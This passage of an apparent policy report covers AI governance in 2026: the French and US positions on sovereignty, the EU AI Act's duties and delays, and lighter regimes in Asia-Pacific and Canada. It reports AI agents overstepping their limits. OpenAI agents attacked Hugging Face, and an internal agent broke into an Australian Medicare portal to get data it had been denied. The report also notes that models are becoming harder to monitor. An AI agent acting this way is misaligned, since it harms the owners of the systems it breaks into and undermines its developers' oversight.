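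France followed the UN proposal with a European industrial initiative. In early December, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a summit at the Élysée, where Mistral and ASML announced that they would build computing infrastructure in Europe to train and run advanced models. The leaders of France, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland and Croatia signed a pledge with eight large companies, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. The signatories estimate that the companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to the European economy by 2030–2035. The Commission is also preparing a fund to invest in AI, chips and satellite communications.

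The pledge supports European frontier models but doesn't create the pooled, open model that Macron described in New York. He has little time left to build it, because French law bars him from standing again in 2027. Polls suggest the National Rally will reach the presidential run-off, and Bloomberg reported in June that investors were unsure what the party would do about technology.

### American technology for sovereign partners

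At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said independent nations need "strategic autonomy" and offered American technology as the way to get it. According to Brookings, the American AI Exports Program would let partners build their own services on American chips, cloud and models while keeping sensitive data inside their borders. A related initiative would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the package. Several US agencies would help finance the exports, and a Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would help countries use them.

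This is a good offer for many governments. They would get better systems sooner than they could build them, and a domestic company might get a share of the work. But keeping data at home doesn't protect a country from losing access to the model that processes it. The Commerce Department made this risk clear four months after Kratsios's speech.

The administration's other project is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. VOA (2026) reports that the coalition's stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure. The main worry was China, although the State Department denied wanting to isolate any country.

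Helberg has attacked the French idea in an essay on "the trap of digital sovereignty". Freilich's *Pax Silica*, in a partisan German-language magazine, quotes his argument that trusted partners who combine one country's computing power with another's minerals, talent or capital can achieve what no closed-off state can. The French economist Julien Pillot replied that if Europe spends years building systems to American standards, leaving will eventually be too expensive to be a real choice. Helberg is right about efficiency, and the chip industry already works this way. But a partner can supply something essential and still have no influence over the most powerful member, and Pillot's concern becomes more serious the longer the arrangement lasts.

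### Who signed the San Francisco Declaration

The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined Pax Silica in June 2026, according to *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (Evertiq, 2026). They joined within two weeks of the cut in access, which suggests that the cut didn't push every European government towards the French position. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, published by the left-leaning French outlet Mediapart, called the move a capitulation. France was among the loudest sceptics and described the coalition as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). That article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reason to play up Western disagreements, but it attributes the phrase to Euronews.

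On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). France, Germany and the European Commission did not sign. According to A News, Helberg's list of those he expected to sign the following week included Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission, but not France. No report that the four had signed had appeared by late November.

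EU governments objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A footnote in the final text explains that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The definitions are still broad. "Sensitive technologies", for example, include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give a hostile party a meaningful advantage.

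The declaration is non-binding and comes with no money, as Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* points out. Five proposed working groups are meant to put it into practice, in areas including "pro-innovation policy frameworks", supply chains, and security and resilience. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what these groups could deliver within six months. China's foreign ministry criticised closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

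The signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and agree to protect the supply chain from hostile outsiders, but the United States does not promise to keep its models available to the other signatories. The only AI cut-off that allies experienced in June came from the United States. A promise of continued access would be more useful than the five working groups to a government that wants the kind of sovereignty Kratsios offered.

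Some countries have ties to both the French and American camps. The United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco while its fund was financing one of France's largest data-centre projects. India also signed, although it had co-chaired the Paris summit and Macron regards it as an important partner aligned with neither the United States nor China. Both countries are following Brookings' advice to have more than one supplier.

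### Inspection and the off switch

France's best safety argument is that a government with jurisdiction over an AI developer can demand the model's weights, the training records and the logs of what AI agents did. A foreign customer usually sees only the model's answers. Open weights extend some of this access to researchers in any country, who can examine the model without asking a company for permission.

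Mistral is French but privately owned, so to inspect its models French officials would need legal powers, which in Europe come mainly from the AI Act, and people skilled enough to use them. A government can sometimes test a model without owning it, as when Britain's institute helped test Fable 5 with only Anthropic's goodwill. Ownership also doesn't guarantee control. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July but failed to control them.

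Opponents answer that every additional frontier developer is another place where something can go wrong. A laboratory trying to catch up also has a reason to cut its testing short. A defender of the pooled model could reply that one shared project might replace several national ones, and that governments could insist on more caution than investors would. Both claims are plausible, but no one has tried the pooled model with frontier AI.

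The sharpest conflict is over who can switch a model off. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours, which made the model unreliable for its French users but also let the company withdraw it while repairing the safeguards. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, American officials could not have cut off a French hospital's access, but nobody could have stopped criminals from using it either. Bengio, whose 2026 report warned that open-weight models cannot be recalled, still supports pooling resources, which suggests that he sees the problem as unrestricted release rather than more countries having advanced AI.

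The partners could also give each participating government its own copy of the weights without publishing them. No member could then cut off another's access, and a limited group of custodians could still repair or withdraw a dangerous model. But poorer countries outside the group would not get the weights, and thieves would have more copies to steal. Macron asked for an open model, so he would have to give up part of his offer to the rest of the world.

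The American approach keeps the most capable models in fewer hands, which makes them easier to guard. The signatories in San Francisco therefore focused on theft, illicit transfer and hostile control. They did not agree to test models or to prepare for a developer losing control of its own models.

Dependence can also make a government reluctant to regulate. Vance warned in Paris that America would not accept tighter rules on its technology companies, and a government that needs their models for its hospitals and cyberdefence has more to lose by ignoring him. The European leaders at the December summit pledged to keep control over how they regulate companies in their own jurisdictions. But a government may be just as reluctant to regulate a domestic champion. A French government that has spent years persuading companies to rely on Mistral would find it hard to order Mistral to withdraw a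 model.

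## Binding rules in the European Union and the disputes among its members

In December, European leaders pledged to keep their rules under their own control, and those rules include the AI Act, the EU's binding law on AI. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. In 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties that protect people from everyday harms, but left those on frontier developers in place. The argument over "delaying the AI Act" was therefore mostly about products like hiring software and medical devices, and much less about models like Mythos 5.

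### The two main parts of the AI Act

One part of the Act regulates what people use AI for. A system is high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device. Its developer must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make sure that a person can oversee the system. The classification depends little on how advanced the model is, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even though a far more capable chatbot that writes poems is not.

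The other part regulates general-purpose models, whatever people do with them. Every developer of such a model must document it, share information with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. They also include loss of control, which Lutnick left off his list for CAISI.

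The Act uses computing power as a first test of which models pose systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. A FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimals. The threshold in California's law is ten times higher.

Training compute is a crude guide to danger, because a smaller model with the right training data could be better at hacking or biology than a larger one. But developers can estimate it before training starts, while they can't know exactly what a model can do until it has been tested. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

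### One developer's duties

Suppose a company with an annual worldwide turnover of €10 billion trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell it in the EU. With 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, training would take nearly five months.

The total is five times the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue against the presumption when it sends the notification, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts its arguments.

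Before release, the company prepares the documentation, customer information, copyright policy and training summary that all general-purpose models need. If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a representative within the bloc. Because the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, where testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. The company must assess and reduce the risks it finds, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that publishing the weights would not exempt the company from these extra duties.

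The company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. Afterwards it must keep assessing the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

If the company negligently skips the evaluation, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. With a turnover of €10 billion, the company could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

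A fine of €300 million is about 11 days' turnover for this company. If it sold a system that the Act bans, the maximum fine would be 7% of turnover, or €700 million. In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a frontier model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which summarises a report by the German technology site Heise. A company that earns billions of euros in Europe would probably fear these measures more than the fine.

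### The Code of Practice

The Act's duty to "assess and mitigate" systemic risk doesn't tell engineers what steps to take, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

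OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Elon Musk's xAI, which sued Colorado over its AI law, accepted the Code's commitments on catastrophic risk but signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach.

Under the Code's safety chapter, companies still write their own frameworks and decide which levels of risk are acceptable, much as they did under the Seoul commitments. But they must give the frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the duties behind them are legally binding. Meta, which did not sign the Code, has the same duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signing gives a company a modest advantage if it is fined, because the Commission must take the company's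 commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a set of amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed it as part of a broader package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start.

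| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
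| Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those inside products. Developers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay, although the original Act already gave them extra time for models on the market before August 2025.

The new bans in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cover apps built to undress people in photographs. They also cover any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if its developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this, so a general image generator with weak filters could be illegal. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual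 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The Omnibus weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, is therefore nearly right to conclude that "nothing already in force was rolled back". It is also right that calling the Omnibus a delay of the whole Act is misleading.

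The Omnibus also moves machinery to a sectoral approach, in which the rules for machines will have to incorporate the AI Act's requirements, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. It gives the AI Office more power over products built on general-purpose models when the same corporate group makes both the model and the product. The AI Office, rather than a national regulator, will therefore usually supervise a chatbot whose developer also trained the model.

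### What the member governments wanted

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in the EU's AI rules in June 2025, complaining that they would take effect before common standards existed. Politicians in Poland and Czechia were open to the idea. The next month, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

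France and Germany had made a similar request the day before, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025. They jointly asked for a 12-month delay of the high-risk rules. The EU eventually delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months.

Their request did not cover the rules on frontier models, although both governments had once opposed such rules. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, which was then a few months old. By the time of the Berlin summit, Mistral had signed the Code of Practice, and most of the companies with the heaviest duties were American. Both facts made the frontier rules easier for France to accept, but they don't prove why France left those rules out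 of the request.

France and Germany agreed on delay but have different ideas of sovereignty. France wants Europe to have its own frontier models and stayed out of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition that Germany joined. German industry is strong in machines and cars, so it has much to gain from simpler rules for manufacturers that put AI into their products, particularly the change for machinery. A French developer of general-purpose models gains little from that change.

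Other governments are hard to classify as simply for or against regulation. Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025 that introduced prison sentences for harmful deepfakes, while others were asking for more time. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2026, led a "Dublin Declaration" in October on trustworthy, safe and sovereign AI. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, said it committed Europe to AI that serves people, according to Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit?*. Governments could agree with that whether or not they wanted the delay.

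The best-documented resistance to the delay came from Brussels and campaigners rather than national governments. The governments accepted the delay when the Council, which represents them, gave the Omnibus final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

### The arguments for postponement

The main argument for delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard turns that into a test a company can run. Without one, a small maker of hiring software has to pay lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept. Danish Standards, the national standards body, cites the lack of standards as a reason for the postponement in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The Omnibus also cites member states' slowness in setting up the authorities and certification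 arrangements the Act requires.

That second reason is awkward for the governments that wanted more time, because they had known the deadline since 2024 and were responsible for some of the lateness. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 will have to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws. The EU could have kept the original date and suspended fines until the standards appeared, but companies would still have had legal duties they couldn't interpret, and customers might have sued them. The argument for some delay is therefore good, though it would be much weaker a second time. The new dates are fixed, so companies will presumably ask for another postponement if the standards are late again.

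Cost is a related argument. The legislators found that the compliance burden was heavier than expected, and extended relief meant for small companies to somewhat larger ones. Simpler paperwork saves money permanently. Delay mostly moves the expense to a later year, though it can lower the total if companies can then follow a finished standard instead of inventing their own procedures. The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared for August 2026, because competitors that did nothing can now postpone the expense by 16 months.

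The contents of the Omnibus don't fit very well with critics' suspicion that the EU was giving in to American pressure. The postponed duties fall largely on employers, banks and manufacturers, many of them European, while the frontier duties, which fall mostly on American companies, were not postponed. A Commission that mainly wanted to please Washington would probably have done the reverse. But American companies also sell hiring and credit software, so they benefited from the delay, and American pressure may have made European politicians more receptive to it. In Paris, Vance had attacked European technology laws, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

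Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, argues that safety and innovation reinforce each other and that innovation depends on trust, according to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026). If she is right, the EU postponed the wrong rules. The trust argument is strongest for harms that people notice, such as software unfairly refusing them a loan, and the postponed high-risk rules cover those harms.

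### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The AI Office called each a "simple request for information", but a company that ignores a request under Article 91 of the AI Act, or gives a misleading answer, risks the same maximum fine as one that skips its safety tests.

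One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 received the copyright questions, and that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model. Virkkunen said it did so because advanced models are increasingly hard to assess and testing them takes expertise and enough time.

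OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

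On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission seems not to have opened an investigation yet, although Euronews called this one. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could still open an investigation, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She also said developers sometimes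 don't know what their own agents are doing.

That remark points to a weakness in any duty to report incidents. The Code of Practice gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI did not find that the agents in the July attack were probably its own until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. A developer that watched its agents less closely could take much longer to learn of its involvement and still meet the deadline. The requirement to monitor models may therefore matter more than the requirement to report.

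The Commission may also find that the law doesn't cover the July attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that this exemption applies to the companies' tests, according to Constantin. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The lawyers' argument is weaker for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had already released when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is hard to describe all of this as testing before release. The exemption fits the unreleased model that the agents also used much better. If it does protect that model, European law is weakest during a developer's own tests of unfinished models, where the Hugging Face attack suggests the danger is greatest. The attack also took place three weeks before the Commission's powers began, so the AI Office may find it easier to act on what the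 companies have done since.

The Commission needs to test models itself to check what developers tell it. Rules that took effect on 10 August set out how developers must give it access and how it appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models. But only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when a member of the European Parliament asked earlier in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They oversee companies that can release several frontier models in a year.

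In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as the results of safety evaluations and the amount of computing power used. A developer that understated its computing power could avoid the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission would need an independent way to detect this.

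## Light laws and voluntary standards in Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia

To different degrees, the governments of Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia promote AI through a law or a national strategy, rely on guidance and testing to make it safe, and keep penalties few or small. The European Commission can fine a frontier developer hundreds of millions of euros, but no authority in these four countries has a comparable power under an AI law. Japan's AI law has no fines, and the largest fine under South Korea's is about $20,000. Canada has no general AI law. Australia set aside its plan for mandatory rules in December 2025, then promised new ones in November 2026.

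One argument for a light law is that officials can rewrite guidance in weeks, while a statute written with chatbots in mind may fit badly when companies start selling agents. Another is that safety institutes usually depend on developers to hand over their models, and a company that doesn't expect punishment may be more open about what went wrong. A third is that stricter laws could drive away investment. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave this reason in July 2026 for not wanting to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

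### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act came fully into force that September, according to El Balad, an Arabic-language news site. The Act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national AI plan, and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, officials can study the case and give advice, but they have to use other laws to punish anyone.

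The government is focused on catching up. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the headquarters that "AI will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive", according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She promised more than 1 trillion yen for AI, and a government chatbot for over 100,000 officials. She also announced at the meeting that Japan wanted to host an AI summit. The Japan News' *Japan Aims to Host AI Summit in 2028* (2025) says the government hoped to lead international discussion of "trustworthy AI" and to attract companies and talent.

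Japan's AI Safety Institute, which opened in 2024, publishes guides on how to test models, but it can't compel a developer to follow them. Internationally, Japan relies on the Hiroshima process, which it launched in 2023 while it chaired the G7. The resulting voluntary code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to test for risks, publish their models' limitations and share information about incidents. The OECD collects companies' own accounts of how they follow the code, which makes their practices easier to compare, but companies that do badly face no penalty.

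On 9 November 2026 Takaichi spoke by video to the meeting at which France launched the 2026 Paris Call. She named loss of control and cyberattacks as new security challenges. According to her own account of the speech, reproduced in ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026), she said that governments shared the goal of safe frontier AI but could take different approaches to it, including to oversight. She promised to urge other countries to use the Hiroshima process and said Japan was reviewing its AI law. Japan did not join the Paris Call. The next day the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said it was too early to prejudge any approach.

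Takaichi's position is partly reasonable, since two countries can test the same model under different laws and still compare results. But she also said that the effects of these risks cross borders. If they do, weak oversight in one country can harm people in another, who then have a legitimate interest in how the first country supervises its developers. Japan was also selective in its caution about making commitments. Six days after the Paris meeting, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, the American-led text on AI supply chains, although that text includes no request for governments to supervise developers.

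### South Korea's threshold

South Korea went further than Japan by making some safety duties binding. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, along with a decree that fills in the details. Most of the act is still industrial policy. In the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles come under AI technology and industry, and one sets out the obligation to ensure AI safety.

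That obligation applies only to the largest models. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria: training compute above 10^26 FLOP, use of state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The law firm Baker Botts, describing the ministry's draft notice, also says the compute threshold applies together with other, risk-based criteria. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks, manage incidents, and report to the government by set deadlines.

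The hypothetical company from the European example would not have these duties, because its model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, half the Korean threshold. With the same 10,000 chips, the company would have to train for about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and the duties would apply only if the model also met the other criteria.

In Korea, the company would still have to tell users in advance that they are dealing with generative AI, and label realistic images, audio and video. If it had no office there, it would also need a local representative, because its turnover of €10 billion is far above the 1 trillion won ($662 million) threshold for that requirement.

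In January, South Korea's science ministry believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the safety duties, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Models released since then may well meet them. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk had started the previous August, although Korean officials called their own duties a world first.

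The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. That is about a minute's turnover for the company in the example, compared with 11 days' under the AI Act. The Korea Herald says the ministry will fine a company only if it ignores an order to correct a problem, although the law firm Cooley (2026) lists failure to appoint a representative as a separate ground. The orders may worry a company more than the fine, because the ministry can also order it to suspend what it is doing.

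For at least the first year, which covers most of 2026, the ministry is mostly not fining or even investigating companies, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations. It may extend this grace period. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. But IAPP quotes official documents saying that the grace period is meant to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

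Even so, small companies have complained. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey by the country's Startup Alliance in which 98% of 101 AI start-ups had no system for complying. They worry mainly about the separate category of "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as healthcare and loan decisions. The ministry can take up to 60 days to confirm whether a product qualifies. Their complaint is therefore about the rules on everyday harms, not the duties for the largest models.

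South Korea's government has continued to favour promoting AI. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when making purchases, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). On 6 November, the presidential council on AI strategy decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. The preference for amending existing laws is understandable, since members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, as Kim (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*.

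The council allowed for fast legislation if the misuse of AI puts people's lives or basic rights at real risk and existing law can't deal with it. That wording fits a person using AI for fraud better than an AI agent that attacks without being told to. Ten days later Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, criticised the same gap, saying the Act leaves it unclear who is liable when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident, and how victims get compensation (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The council has also set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

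### Canada without an AI law

In 2022, Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have put duties on companies behind high-impact systems. The bill died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had the governor general end the parliamentary session, which cancels unfinished bills. His successor, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first AI minister that May. In one of his first speeches, Solomon said Canada would put less weight on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI.

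Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had promised a new national AI strategy by the end of March 2026, but a year into the job he could only say it was coming "very soon", according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished?*. Researchers and business leaders complained that the delay kept them from making long-term plans because they didn't know where regulation would go. A light approach is supposed to spare companies that uncertainty.

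Canada's safety institute opened in November 2024. Its first prominent case followed a shooting that killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, and had little to do with frontier risk. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but had not told the police, and the shooter had got round the ban with a second account. By April the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). OpenAI also promised to set up a direct contact with the national police.

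OpenAI opened its files without a law requiring it to, which partly supports the argument about cooperation. But it did so just after the government had threatened to legislate. Solomon had told the company to protect children "or the hammer comes down".

After the attack on Hugging Face, Solomon returned to the subject of frontier safety. In September 2026 he said that safe AI would need "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation", according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He and Carney proposed an international "technology stability board" that would test models before release. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on federal computer systems, Solomon called the board urgent but would not say whether it would definitely be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety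 board* (2026).

At home Solomon has offered less. The same day he gave the Canadian institute C$2 million for research on cybersecurity. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI spends more than US$500,000 a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour, which comes to about C$2 million every three days. Solomon has also promised a regulator "with teeth", which could fine companies up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. But BetaKit's *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* says the regulator would cover privacy and social media, so it might not have any say over how developers test their agents.

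### Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails

In 2024 an Australian Senate committee recommended an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI. His successor, Tim Ayres, put them on hold in the National AI Plan he released in December 2025. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) described this as giving business what it wanted.

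The plan relied on existing laws. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe* cites a review that found people have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods, and points to online safety codes and the criminal ban on non-consensual deepfakes. These measures protect customers and victims of abusive images, but do little for an organisation if someone else's AI agent breaks into its website. For newer risks, the government announced an AI Safety Institute, which opened in early 2026 to monitor the technology and advise regulators.

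Albanese changed direction on 15 July 2026, before he knew about the Medicare breach, by announcing mandatory national standards, a new Office of AI in his own department, and legislation for early 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called this a reversal, while ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, thought the government had still chosen softer standards over hard regulation. Each was right about a different part of the plan. The firmest promises in July covered data centres' power and water use and the copyright of artists and journalists, while duties for frontier developers came only after the breach.

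### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, drawing on almost 100 pages of documents that the government released to parliament.

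The agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the internal code and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and officials agreed.

OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It found the breach during a review of old agent runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face, and had written it up by 12 August, 54 days after the event. It waited another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed the agency's address for tip-offs from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours later.

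The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the incident as low impact, and a briefing for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute both heard about the incident on 19 September. The institute was responsible for monitoring AI risks, but the agency's head of security had not yet contacted it, and it heard only after someone in the minister's office asked whether anyone had told it.

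A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state websites in Australia, and it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it told anyone. He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, so they contacted technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

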